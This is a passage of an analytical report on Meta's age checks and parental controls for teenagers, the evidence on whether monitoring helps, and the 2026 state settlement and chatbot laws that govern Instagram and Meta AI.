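The survey measured what parents knew less than two months into a new law, and Meta has had time to improve since then. Meta (2026) reported that by the end of June it had removed more than 750,000 Australian accounts that it assessed as belonging to under-16s. But it could still have missed a large share of under-16s if many more remained. The survey is better evidence of how many Meta missed, and it gives good reason to doubt that Meta was finding most under-16s in early 2026.

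Independent testers can't measure age prediction well with newly created accounts, which lack the history the software relies on. They would do better to recruit teenagers who already have accounts, confirm their ages and check which settings Meta has given them. With 1,000 randomly chosen 16- and 17-year-olds, an observed error rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The testers should report results separately for teenagers who had claimed to be adults.

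The judgment requires annual testing of each method, and an independent auditor will report to the states on Meta's compliance. Parents will benefit much more from those tests if the error rates become public.

### Privacy objections and safeguards

EFF's main objection is that Meta has to check everybody to find the teenagers. Adults could lose anonymity, and documents or face scans could leak. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also objected to "invasive age assurance" for all users, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

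Age prediction analyses people's behaviour so that most of them do not have to provide documents. Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions* criticised this as large-scale profiling in place of a dedicated age check. Users may never know that the software has examined their friendships and habits to predict their age.

Meta's use of photos has caused particular concern. In May it announced that software would scan photos and videos for signs that a user was under 13. The announcement originally mentioned "height or bone structure", which Ortutay quoted, but the post no longer includes those words. On 31 July Meta added a correction saying that the software doesn't use biometric data, create "facial fingerprints" or identify the people in a photo. Recognising that a photo shows a child is different from recognising which child it shows, but that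 distinction won't satisfy people who object to the scanning itself.

Meta promises to delete identity documents within 30 days. Under the consent judgment, Meta and its suppliers may keep data collected for age checks only as long as they need it to establish a user's age, and must then delete it within a "reasonable period". EFF objects that the judgment doesn't define that period. Meta can keep some records of how it checked a user's age for as long as it needs them to detect cheating, and must then delete them within 90 days.

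A bigger gap is that the rule covers only data Meta collects for the "sole purpose" of checking age. Age prediction relies largely on likes, posts and friendships that Meta already stores for other reasons, so the rule does little to reduce the data Meta holds. Meta may also keep the resulting label of teenager or adult.

The loss of privacy from requiring proof of age is easier to justify for chatbots that may flirt with a child than for all of Instagram. Meta could ask for proof only when someone wants to open an adult AI character. That would protect teenagers whom age prediction had missed, and adults who declined would lose access only to those characters.

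### Meta's case for checks by app stores

Meta wants laws that require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. In its statement on the settlement, Meta (2026) argued that teenagers move between dozens of apps, so verified ages from the stores would let all of them apply suitable protections. A family would provide proof of age once instead of giving documents to each company. Meta says 88% of US parents support the approach. Meta would keep its own age prediction as a backup and send corrections to the stores.

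The proposal would also shift much of the work, and probably some of the blame, from Meta to Apple and Google. Google has objected that the proposal doesn't cover desktop computers or devices that families share, and may not work for apps already installed on a phone.

Both sides have a commercial interest, but their arguments are compatible. An age range from the app store would be a useful extra signal, especially for the Meta AI app, where new users have no history from which to predict their age. The judgment already requires Meta to consider such signals from Apple and Google. Meta would still need its own checks for a teenager who opens Instagram in a browser or is given a phone registered to a parent.

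## Whether parental controls protect teenagers

Even when Meta correctly identifies a user as a teenager, supervision helps only if a parent enrols, reads the reports, understands them and acts, and the teenager's behaviour then changes. Leaked figures suggest that few families enrolled when supervision was new. Research on whether parental monitoring helps is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns social media, not chatbots.

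### How many families enrol

Meta doesn't publish the share of teenagers under supervision. The best figure available comes from The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, in which anonymous sources said that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned supervision on by the end of 2022. Among families who had enrolled, only a single-digit percentage of parents had changed any of their child's settings, according to the same report, as quoted by Social Media Today.

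Out of 1,000 teenagers on Instagram, fewer than 100 had supervision, and fewer than 10 had a parent who had used it to change a setting. Instagram had introduced supervision only that year, and enrolment has probably risen since. Some parents may have read the reports and decided the settings were fine.

Few people seem to have used Meta's parental controls in virtual reality either. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher turned whistleblower, told the US Senate that the company's own data showed people in VR "overwhelmingly don't use parental supervision tools".

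In April 2026 Meta wrote that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year. It repeated the claim in May as a sign that the tools "are useful for families". Meta gave no starting figure either time, so the claim could be true at very different levels of enrollment. The table assumes that the total number of teenagers on Meta's apps stayed the same.

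| Share supervised a year earlier | Share after doubling | Teenagers still unsupervised, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 5% | 10% | 900 |
| 10% | 20% | 800 |
| 25% | 50% | 500 |

If the share of teenagers under supervision was still below 10% in 2025, as it was in 2022, a doubling would leave at least four in five without supervision. Meta could clear this up by publishing the percentage of teenagers who are supervised.

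More enrolment in supervision doesn't necessarily mean more protection. A parent can loosen the 13+ setting only through supervision, so some families may have enrolled because the teenager wanted fewer restrictions. Meta hasn't said how many parents made settings stricter and how many relaxed them.

Ortutay cited a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly. If a fifth of teenagers had supervision, and regular companion users were as likely to have it as anyone else, 400 of every 1,000 teenagers would use companions regularly without a supervising parent. But the study wasn't limited to Meta's chatbots, and Meta's supervision can't show parents what happens on other companies' chatbots.

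Surveys may also miss some of the teenagers who matter most here, those whose parents have not set up supervision. Pew Research Center (2025) recruited the 1,458 US teenagers in its survey on social media and chatbots through their parents. This is a normal and careful way to survey minors, but parents who ignore a survey invitation may also be less likely to agree to supervise.

### Whether parents look, understand and act

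Meta has previously published a favorable statistic about a safety feature without disclosing how few people used it. In December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress, Adam Mosseri announced Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, and wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. SBS reported that when states' lawyers questioned him in August 2026, he admitted Meta had not disclosed that only 1% or 2% of accounts had turned them on. If 2% of teenagers turned the reminders on and 90% of those kept them on, 18 in every 1,000 teenagers were using the feature.

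Mosseri told the court that "most teens didn't want" the feature, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Meta later turned it on by default in Teen Accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Mosseri was frustrated that the states' lawyer was focusing on one feature when Meta had launched many.

That defence is weaker because the other features did poorly. According to an internal document shown at the same trial and reported by the legal news service MLex (2026), 33% of teenagers knew about Take a Break and 44% knew about Quiet Time. The document attributed this partly to Meta's strategy of limiting how many users it told about the tools, and how often, "to minimize ecosystem impact". Another document, from 2023, called the reliance on opt-in tools "ineffective" at reducing problematic use.

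These were tools for teenagers, so the figures don't directly measure what parents do. But they weaken the idea that people ignore safety tools only because they can't be bothered. Meta can do a great deal to make a tool visible, and in August 2026 it promised to encourage parents to set up supervision. If Meta published the enrolment rate before and after, it would be easy to check whether this worked.

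Meta's lawyer countered with documents that showed staff trying to go beyond what regulators required. Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, testified that this work had led to Teen Accounts, which he called "an even better solution". He has a point, since default protections work without anyone having to find a setting. According to Meta, 97% of users aged 13 to 15 stayed in the default restrictions. This shows that a default can reach many more teenagers than an optional tool, though not that they like the restrictions, since they need a parent's permission to leave.

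There is less evidence on whether parents understand what Meta shows them. Ipsos (2025) surveyed US parents of teenagers for Meta about its content settings, which were inspired by film ratings. Nine in ten said the settings would make it easier to understand what their teenagers were likely to see, including 41% who said "much easier".

Ipsos asked parents about proposed settings, so they were judging a description. They may have been right, but parents can feel well informed and still be wrong. A better test of topic insights would show parents a week of labels, ask what they thought their child had discussed, and, with the teenagers' permission, compare the answers with the chats. Many parents would probably guess badly, because a label like "Relationships" covers so much.

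The leaked figure on changed settings is the only published number on whether parents act, and it doesn't count the most useful thing a parent can do, which is to talk to the teenager. Meta could ask a sample of supervising parents whether a topic report had led to a conversation. It would also need to ask the teenagers, because they and their parents may remember the conversation very differently.

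### Meta's study of monitoring and compulsive use

The last step matters most, and Meta has studied something close to it. Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), a survey the company ran with the University of Chicago, followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta didn't publish the results, which became public through the lawsuits in Los Angeles and New Mexico in early 2026.

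According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, one in three teenagers and one in ten parents in the survey reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms. The researchers found "no link" between parental monitoring and teenagers' attention to their own use or ability to regulate it, whether they used the data on parents' monitoring or the teenagers' reports of it.

Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, presented the study to the New Mexico jury. She added that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents trying to get them to stop. New Mexico was paying her $1,000 an hour to testify, so she may have been selective in what she emphasised, but the "no link" finding is quoted from the study itself.

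Monitoring may still work despite this. Parents often step in because a child is already using an app too much, and that can hide a real benefit. Suppose one group of teenagers would spend four hours a day on Instagram without limits and another group three. If only the first group's parents set limits, and these cut use by half an hour, the supervised teenagers would spend three and a half hours a day on the app, still more than the unsupervised ones.

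A study of this size could also miss a modest effect. If half the 1,000 teenagers had closely monitoring parents, and monitoring cut the rate of compulsive use from 33% to 28%, a simple comparison of the two groups would miss the difference more than half the time.

"Monitoring" in the study covers more than the use of Meta's supervision tools, and includes a parent asking about Instagram at dinner. But the study does weaken the claim that teenagers get into trouble mainly because their parents aren't paying attention. Many of the parents were trying, and it wasn't clear that their efforts were enough.

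In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published before the trials, Meta accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of having "selectively cited" internal documents. It could address that complaint for Project MYST by releasing the full study.

### Studies that found a benefit

Other researchers are more optimistic. Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues reviewed studies of social media policies around the world for *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal. They found that parental monitoring was largely effective in reducing the harms of social media and screen time, according to NPR's *5 tips for parents worried about their kids' screen time* (2026).

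A review of many studies should normally count for more than one unpublished survey, but it is still limited by the weaknesses of those studies. Families who monitor closely tend to differ from other families in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the monitoring.

Researchers at the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank, found that children were far less likely to spend four or more hours a day on social media if they had good self-control or had parents who restricted screen time, supervised them and kept up a strong relationship with them. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern Lembke described. But the strong relationship may explain most of the result. If so, a parent who installs the controls but rarely talks to the child is unlikely to get the same benefit.

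Experiments avoid this problem by changing the rules and observing the effects. The UK government (2026) ran pilots with families of 13- to 17-year-olds in which some teenagers had a time limit on social media, some had a curfew from 21:00 to 07:00, and some removed the apps. Researchers then collected the families' accounts of how it had gone.

The time limit caused anger and distress, and many teenagers got around it by using other devices and platforms. The curfew improved sleep the most consistently, families found it the fairest, and many kept it after the study ended. Once a parent had set it up, it ran automatically with little further effort. But teenagers responded by using social media more before the cut-off and early in the morning, and their daytime use hardly changed.

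This research was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much sleep an average teenager would gain, and it was about social media, not chatbots. The result is still useful to a parent choosing between Meta's controls, because sleep mode is the closest thing Meta offers to the curfew. Sleep mode might help a teenager who confides in a chatbot late at night in the same way.

Better evidence is coming from Stanford's *Youth Well-being Project*, which is running experiments with about 1,000 parents and their children aged 9 to 14. The experiments compare limits that parents impose with limits that families agree on together. The project's partner, Qustodio, sells parental control software and would gain from a favourable result. A separate randomised trial, *Reducing Adolescent Social Media Use* (2025), is due to run until the end of 2027, but it tests payments and commitment devices, not parental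 controls.

### Whether the tools themselves work

Even careful parents can't protect teenagers with tools that don't work. In 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook safety director turned whistleblower, tested whether such tools work with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They published the results with Fairplay and two other campaign groups as *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

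The testers started from a list of 53 safety features on Meta's website and tested 47 of them on Instagram, in March and again in June and July 2025. They set up accounts for an invented teenager, a supervising parent, and adults or teenagers who might want to harm someone. They used each new teenage account straight after creating it and again two weeks later, and recorded their screens.

| Rating | What it meant | Features |
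|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but with a serious limitation | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as Meta described | 8 (17%) |

One serious failure was that in March an adult could message a teenager who didn't follow them, even though Meta had said this was impossible. Meta later appeared to have fixed this, which is a good argument for outside testing. But nine of the red features couldn't be triggered and seemed to have been dropped, so they cast more doubt on Meta's list of achievements than on the current app's safety.

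The scoring was strict, especially for parental controls. A feature that was off by default and had to be found and set up could be rated yellow at best, so supervision could never be rated green, however well it worked. The rule is reasonable because few people use optional tools, but it means the 17% isn't simply the share of tools that work.

A tool that a determined teenager can get around in three minutes may still help one who never tries. The testers acknowledged that they hadn't measured how often teenagers came to harm. Tests of this kind can show what happens when a teenager tries to get around a tool, but not how many teenagers try.

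Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to an Associated Press story carried by The Independent. The company said teenagers placed under the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Those are the right outcomes to measure. If Meta has the data, publishing it with a proper comparison group would answer Béjar much better than the statement did.

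Béjar isn't neutral, since he testified against Meta in Los Angeles, and neither are the campaign groups. But a later audit supports their conclusion and suggests that the problem goes beyond Meta. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* describes tests on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in which 51 of 86 features were broken, hard to find or missing.

Teenagers can also avoid supervision when the tools work as intended, because parents see only the accounts they have linked. Some teenagers keep a second Instagram account, often called a finsta, that their parents don't know about. In *Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, Norring (2026) included a Meta document describing an effort "to encourage teens to create their first Finsta account" and to teach them to switch between accounts. Norring, who lost her son to a counterfeit pill, campaigns for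 online safety.

The effort would have weakened supervision, though the document doesn't show that Meta wanted to defeat it. Teenagers also have harmless reasons for a second account, such as sharing silly photos with close friends. A parent who sets a 15-minute limit on one account may want to ask about others.

### The missing research on chatbots

No published study appears to compare families who use a chatbot's parental controls with similar families who don't. The controls are new, and Meta hasn't yet released the one that lets parents turn off AI characters.

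Researchers have tested whether the chatbot companies' tools work as promised, a step that comes before testing whether they protect teenagers. The missing alerts in the ChatGPT tests, for example, show that an attentive parent who has enrolled can still receive no alert. They can't show what parents do when an alert arrives, or whether the teenager is better off afterwards.

The social media studies may not apply well to chatbots. With a feed, people worry mostly about too much time or bad content, which time limits and filters address. But a teenager might spend only 20 minutes a day with a chatbot and still come to rely on it more than on any friend. A time limit could barely reduce that reliance, or could make the teenager value those 20 minutes more.

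To test whether parental controls protect teenagers, Meta could take a random sample of teenagers' accounts, send the parents of a randomly chosen half a prominent invitation to supervise, and later survey both groups of teenagers. The groups should be alike in everything but the invitation, so the tendency of worried parents to supervise more would not distort the comparison.

The study would have to be large. Suppose a third of teenagers say they find it hard to stop talking to the assistant, and supervision lowers that by five percentage points. If every invited family enrolled and nobody else did, a study with about 1,300 teenagers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the invitation persuaded only one family in five, the difference between the groups would shrink to one point, and Meta would need about 34,000 teenagers in each group. A study of that size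 is far beyond most universities but manageable for a company with as many users as Meta.

Parents and teenagers would have to consent to the survey, and an outside group should analyse the results. Before the survey starts, Meta should also commit to publishing the results, since Project MYST became public only through litigation.

### Whose job it is

The day Meta announced topic insights in April 2026, Josh Golin of Fairplay accused the company of "once again putting the burden on parents". In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask Meta* (2026), he argued that the main function of Meta's chatbots was to keep young people on the platform by encouraging unhealthy emotional connections to them. He wanted Meta to "pull the plug on chatbots for minors".

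The evidence on enrolment supports his first point. If most parents never set up supervision, a protection that depends on it does not protect most teenagers.

He is also right that the reports don't address attachment. A parent may learn that "Relationships" came up again this week, but the assistant will talk to the teenager the same way as before.

Golin's claim about the chatbots' main function is harder to accept as stated. Teenagers also use Meta AI for schoolwork, and he gave no evidence in his statement about what Meta designed the assistant to do. By April, Meta had also suspended teenagers' access to the characters, which were the chatbots most likely to encourage attachment. Golin also wrote that nearly two-thirds of Instagram's safety tools "did not work or were nonexistent", but that count included tools that worked unless someone tried to get around them.

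In the same announcement, Meta said that the insights "complement the safety protections already built into AI experiences" and offered questions to help parents start "non-judgmental conversations". It also introduced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council, which had advised on the design of the insights. The council includes members affiliated with the National Council for Suicide Prevention and several US universities.

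If the automatic protections work well, this is a reasonable division of labour, because teenagers whose parents never enrol are still protected and the others get parental controls as well. But Meta AI did poorly in outside tests in 2025. Expert advice may well have improved the product since, but a council's approval is no substitute for measuring whether teenagers are safer.

The emphasis on conversation has support outside Meta. UNICEF USA's *Restrictions Alone Won't Keep Kids Safe Online. Here's What Research Says Might* (2026) argues that parents should teach children how to handle life online, and suggests that a good habit may protect a child more than any rule.

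Some Meta employees made a criticism much like Golin's. In October 2023, after state attorneys general sued the company, staff discussed the lawsuit in an internal chat, which Lanier (2026) gave to the Senate in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*. "Like nobody is asking us to build 30 tools," one wrote. They thought the states wanted Meta to stop optimising teenagers' feeds for engagement, and that the company was building tools to avoid making that change.

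Lanier, who represented the plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, chose the extract. It concerns feeds and predates parental controls for AI, but the same question applies to chatbots. Meta could change how the assistant responds to every teenager who starts treating it as a close friend. A report to parents is also worth having, but it reaches far fewer people and requires much more of them.

### When the parent is the danger

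Both sides of that argument mostly assume that the parent wants to help, but some teenagers need help dealing with a parent. A boy might ask Meta AI whether it's normal for his father to hit him. A girl whose parents could throw her out for being gay might ask how to tell whether she is.

Both questions would probably appear as "Relationships", a topic that includes families and self-identity. That label is vague, which frustrates caring parents but protects these two teenagers. If Meta gave parents more detailed reports, as many would like, it would help families with caring parents but could seriously harm teenagers like these. Even the vague label might lead a suspicious father to demand the phone and read the conversation.

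Supervision requires the teenager's agreement, but a 14-year-old who depends on a controlling parent can't easily refuse. Leaving supervision is no safer, because Meta notifies the parent. Only one parent can supervise an account, so an abusive parent who enrols first can keep the other from getting the reports.

These teenagers may also be more likely to have problems with chatbots. Lembke testified that in Project MYST, teenagers who were experiencing trauma were more likely to report problematic use of social media. If the same is true of chatbots, some of the teenagers who most need an adult to notice a problem will be ones whose parents are the wrong people to do it.

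Alerts about suicide and self-harm are the hardest case for parental controls, because the adult who receives them may be the one harming the teenager. If a teenager writes that they want to die because their stepfather is abusing them, notifying the stepfather could be disastrous.

A person already reviews each flagged conversation before Meta sends an alert, which gives Meta a way to reduce this risk. Reviewers could look for signs that the supervising parent is causing the harm and, if they find any, direct the teenager to a crisis line or child protection service instead of alerting the parent. Reviewers would sometimes get it wrong, and some teenagers would never mention the abuse. To limit the harm from mistakes, Meta could keep the alert as the default and make an exception only when something specific in the chat points to the parent.

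It would also help to tell teenagers, before they agree to supervision, exactly what a parent will see and when an alert can go out. A teenager in danger at home could then choose a safer place to ask for help. Some others would use that knowledge to avoid being noticed, but the benefit seems to outweigh that drawback.

### Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI has handled the role of parents differently from Meta. It added parental controls in December 2024, after a lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for users under 18, though they could still use its characters to make things such as videos and stories.

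A ban doesn't require parents to enrol, read anything or make a decision, but it depends almost entirely on the company knowing who is under 18. It also treats all teenagers alike, so a 17-year-old who practised Spanish with a character loses access along with a 13-year-old who was in love with one. Meta's pause on teenagers' access to its own characters has much the same effect, though Meta describes it as temporary.

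OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and planned to give parents more control. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported in 2025 that parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, adjust the rules for how the chatbot behaves, turn off its memory and chat history, and be notified if the company detected acute distress.

The memory control changes the conversation itself. A chatbot that can't remember last week's argument with a friend is probably harder to mistake for a friend, so turning off memory might do more to limit attachment than a list of topics would. It would also make the chatbot somewhat less convenient for schoolwork, since it would no longer remember what the teenager was studying.

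OpenAI's design gives an involved parent more control than Meta's, but it has the same weakness because a parent still has to link the accounts, find the setting and understand why it might matter. Character.AI's design doesn't depend on parents, but it can't stop a teenager from opening another company's app. It isn't clear how many of Character.AI's younger users gave up on AI companions and how many moved to other apps.

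## What the law requires of Meta and what remains voluntary

Meta chose its own parental controls for AI and can still change or drop most of them. Since August 2026, a court order has required Meta to limit teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram in most US states, but it places few limits on chatbots. California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Those laws require warnings and crisis referrals, but not the off switch for AI characters that Meta promised parents in October 2025.

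### Who settled, and for how much

According to ComplexDiscovery, thirty-three states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. They accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use and of misleading families about the risks. A trial of the claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

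The consent judgment puts into effect a broader agreement between Meta and the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists all 51.

Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list. Texas made its own agreement with Meta, announced the same day, and New Mexico had already won a judgment at trial. Florida joined neither agreement. Meta said the new safeguards would apply only in the United States (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). Teenagers in Florida may therefore get them, but neither agreement requires Meta to provide them there.

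Reported totals differ mainly because some include Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) put the multistate deal at up to $17.1 billion and the Texas deal at more than $1 billion, for a total of roughly $18 billion. The number of attorneys general also varies, from 51 without Texas to 52 with it.

Meta may also pay much less than the headline figure. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making matching payments, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), an assessment by the US privacy group EPIC. If that share applies to the $17.1 billion, about $12 billion is guaranteed and $5 billion is conditional. South Dakota, for example, will receive at least $52.6 million and could receive $73.5 million, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney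 General Jackley Announces SD to Receive Minimum $52 Million* (2026).

Meta will pay the states over ten years. They can spend the money on purposes such as expanding the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, but the agreement does not require any of the uses it lists, according to PPC Land. A state gets its first guaranteed payment only after a court enters that state's consent judgment.

### When Meta has to comply

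Most of the changes teenagers will notice, including the new time limit, were not yet due in early December 2026, so their absence then did not mean Meta had broken the agreement. The Massachusetts Attorney General wrote in August that they would arrive over the next four to six months, which means between late December 2026 and late February 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | The judgment takes effect |
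| By 26 September 2026 | Meta's first guaranteed payment falls due |
| Late December 2026 to late February 2027 | Meta introduces the new protections for teenagers |
| 15 January 2027, then every January | Meta makes further payments |
| Late August 2027 | The deadline for checking users' ages passes |
| About 2031 | Independent audits end |
| About 2036 | Most of the safeguards expire |

An independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information will check the company's compliance for five years. The auditor will report regularly and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Most of the safeguards last ten years, so the states will have to find violations themselves for roughly the second half of that time.

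Parents generally can't enforce a judgment between Meta and the states. If the time limit doesn't work on a teenager's account, a parent can record what happened and complain to the state's attorney general, who can take Meta back to court.

### Two hours a day and a block at night

The judgment limits users under 18 to two hours a day by default, and only a parent can lift the limit. The Massachusetts attorney general said the limit covers Instagram and Facebook combined. A combined limit is stricter than Meta's existing parental limits, which Meta lists separately for each app.

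Meta must also block access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block. It must silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Meta must also show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn off autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and the personalised feed, which selects posts based on their behaviour. Parents will be able to turn either off by default for their teenager. Meta must hide the number of likes, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

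The time limit and the night block start without a parent turning them on, so they should also apply to teenagers whose parents never set up supervision.

Meta agreed to similar terms in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported stricter age checks and a two-hour daily limit. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas AG Paxton Announces $1 Billion-Plus Meta Settlement* (2026) also listed hidden likes, silenced notifications during school hours and a night mode that restricts "notifications and other features", which may be weaker than a full block. FOX 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion, overhaul teen features* described the terms as a ten-year framework. None of these reports mentioned controls over AI characters.

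### Whether an hour with a chatbot counts

The judgment is much less useful to a parent worried about chatbots. It covers Facebook and Instagram but excludes direct messaging and Meta's other existing products, so the two-hour limit does not apply to WhatsApp, Messenger or the separate Meta AI app. The judgment also provides for new platforms that Meta may launch, but excludes services whose primary function is AI chat.

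Suppose a 15-year-old in Ohio spends an hour talking to Meta AI in Instagram's messages and then opens her feed. If that conversation counts as direct messaging, she still has her full two hours for the day. If it doesn't, she has one hour left.

The wording leaves this unclear. The conversation takes place among her messages, which is a reason to exclude it from the limit. But the exemption for messages is probably meant to let teenagers reach friends and family, so a state could argue that it covers only messages between people. The answer might also depend on how she opened the assistant, since a conversation that starts from Instagram's search bar isn't obviously a direct message.

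The same doubt applies to the night block. If Meta treats AI chats as messages and leaves messaging open after midnight, a teenager could talk to the assistant at 2 a.m. while the feed is closed. Some teenagers could then turn to the chatbot because the feed is limited, especially if the daily allowance falls to one hour.

The one-hour limit may not count time spent talking to Meta AI inside Instagram's messages. Once the limit arrives, a family can check by noting the remaining time, talking to Meta AI there for ten minutes and looking again. If the remaining time hasn't changed, the parent can use the daily limit in supervision, which does count time spent with AIs.

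The definitions also affect whether the time limit covers the new AI characters. If Meta puts them inside Instagram's messages, they may be exempt as messages. If it releases them in a separate app devoted to AI chat, they would be exempt because that kind of service is excluded. Meta may have other reasons for choosing either design, but the judgment would not clearly apply in either case.

The California attorney general's list of terms includes "enhanced parent supervision tools", but does not include a way to turn off AI characters, limits on their topics or reports on AI chats. The list also includes a promise to maintain, review and improve existing safety measures for teenagers' content, which could help preserve the 13+ setting for Instagram posts. The promise is harder to apply to a chatbot's replies because of the exclusion for messages.

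### Old commitments with a court behind them

EPIC concluded that much of the settlement repeats duties Meta already had or protections it already claimed to offer. EPIC wrote that a growing number of states impose similar requirements by law, and that many of the terms overlap with Teen Accounts and existing parental controls. It described much of the settlement as "a mandate that Meta actually deliver on commitments it has already made".

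EPIC's larger objection was that Meta can still use data about teenagers' behaviour to hold their attention. EPIC thought the unpersonalised feed could do the most to reduce compulsive use, but that feed remains optional. Arturo Béjar, who had tested Instagram's safety tools, made a similar complaint to Ortutay and Grantham-Philips. He called the settlement a "significant milestone" but said it "allows Meta to define harm", and compared the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day.

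The attorneys general mainly argued that the settlement would bring enforceable protections quickly. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, promised "real enforceable protections" within months and "no more waiting". The states could have won more at trial, but they could also have lost or faced years of appeals from Meta. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media called the deal "not perfect" but said it included many protections her organisation had sought across the country.

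The settlement may also have secured terms that a legislature or court could not have imposed. Jackson noted that some critics doubted the restrictions would have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or court order had required them. The critics meant this as an objection, but it also explains why Meta's agreement was valuable to the states. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) made the more general point that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wants.

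Both sides have a good case. EPIC itself saw value in making Meta's existing features an enforceable minimum, and a company is less likely to drop a protection quietly when an auditor is checking. But this advantage applies only to the commitments in the judgment. Meta had also already made its October promises about AI characters, and the attorneys general's list of terms doesn't include them.

### State laws on companion chatbots

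California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies more directly. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Meta's AI characters fit this definition well. Meta AI probably does too, because the law exempts chatbots used only for narrower purposes such as customer service, and teenagers use Meta AI for much more.

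Companies must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. They must publish that procedure. For a user the company knows is a minor, they must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

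These rules would prohibit some of the worst replies that testers got from Meta's chatbots, but they wouldn't limit characters to school, sports and hobbies. For example, a football coach character could tell a 14-year-old that it had missed her all day without breaking the rule on sexual content.

The three-hour reminder is also weak. A teenager who talks to a character for an hour every evening may never see it, even though that habit could matter more than a single long conversation. The extra rules for minors depend on Meta knowing the user's age, so they may not help a teenager it has mistaken for an adult.

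SB 243 doesn't require an off switch or reports to parents. From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports could help researchers and officials, but parents wouldn't learn anything about their own child from them. The law lets a person harmed by a violation sue for an injunction and damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so families don't have to wait for the attorney general to act.

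California's legislature also passed a stricter bill in 2025, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, sexual conversation and certain other harms. Companies would have had to show that a character was suitable before a child could use it, which is close to what topic limits are meant to achieve. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, arguing that such broad restrictions could end up banning the products for minors altogether.

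New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and covers users of every age. Companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither New York's law nor California's gives parents control over which characters a teenager can use.

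Meta could meet both states' main requirements with warnings, crisis messages and filters, without ever releasing the controls it promised.

### Federal bills and the FTC inquiry

Two bills in Congress would go further. One of them, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. Parents would not need an off switch, because teenagers would have no access to the characters. Meta AI might remain available to teenagers if a court or regulator considered it a general assistant rather than a companion.

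Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act, introduced in September 2025, would require companies to link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor could use a companion chatbot. Companies would also have to alert the parent to conversations about suicidal thoughts and block companions that engage in sexually explicit communication.

The CHAT Act is the closest of these measures to what Meta promised, but it would give teenagers more protection when their parents do nothing. Meta planned to leave characters on until a parent acted, while the bill would keep them off until a parent consented. However, a teenager with an abusive or absent parent might have no way to get consent. Neither bill creates a duty for Meta unless it becomes law.

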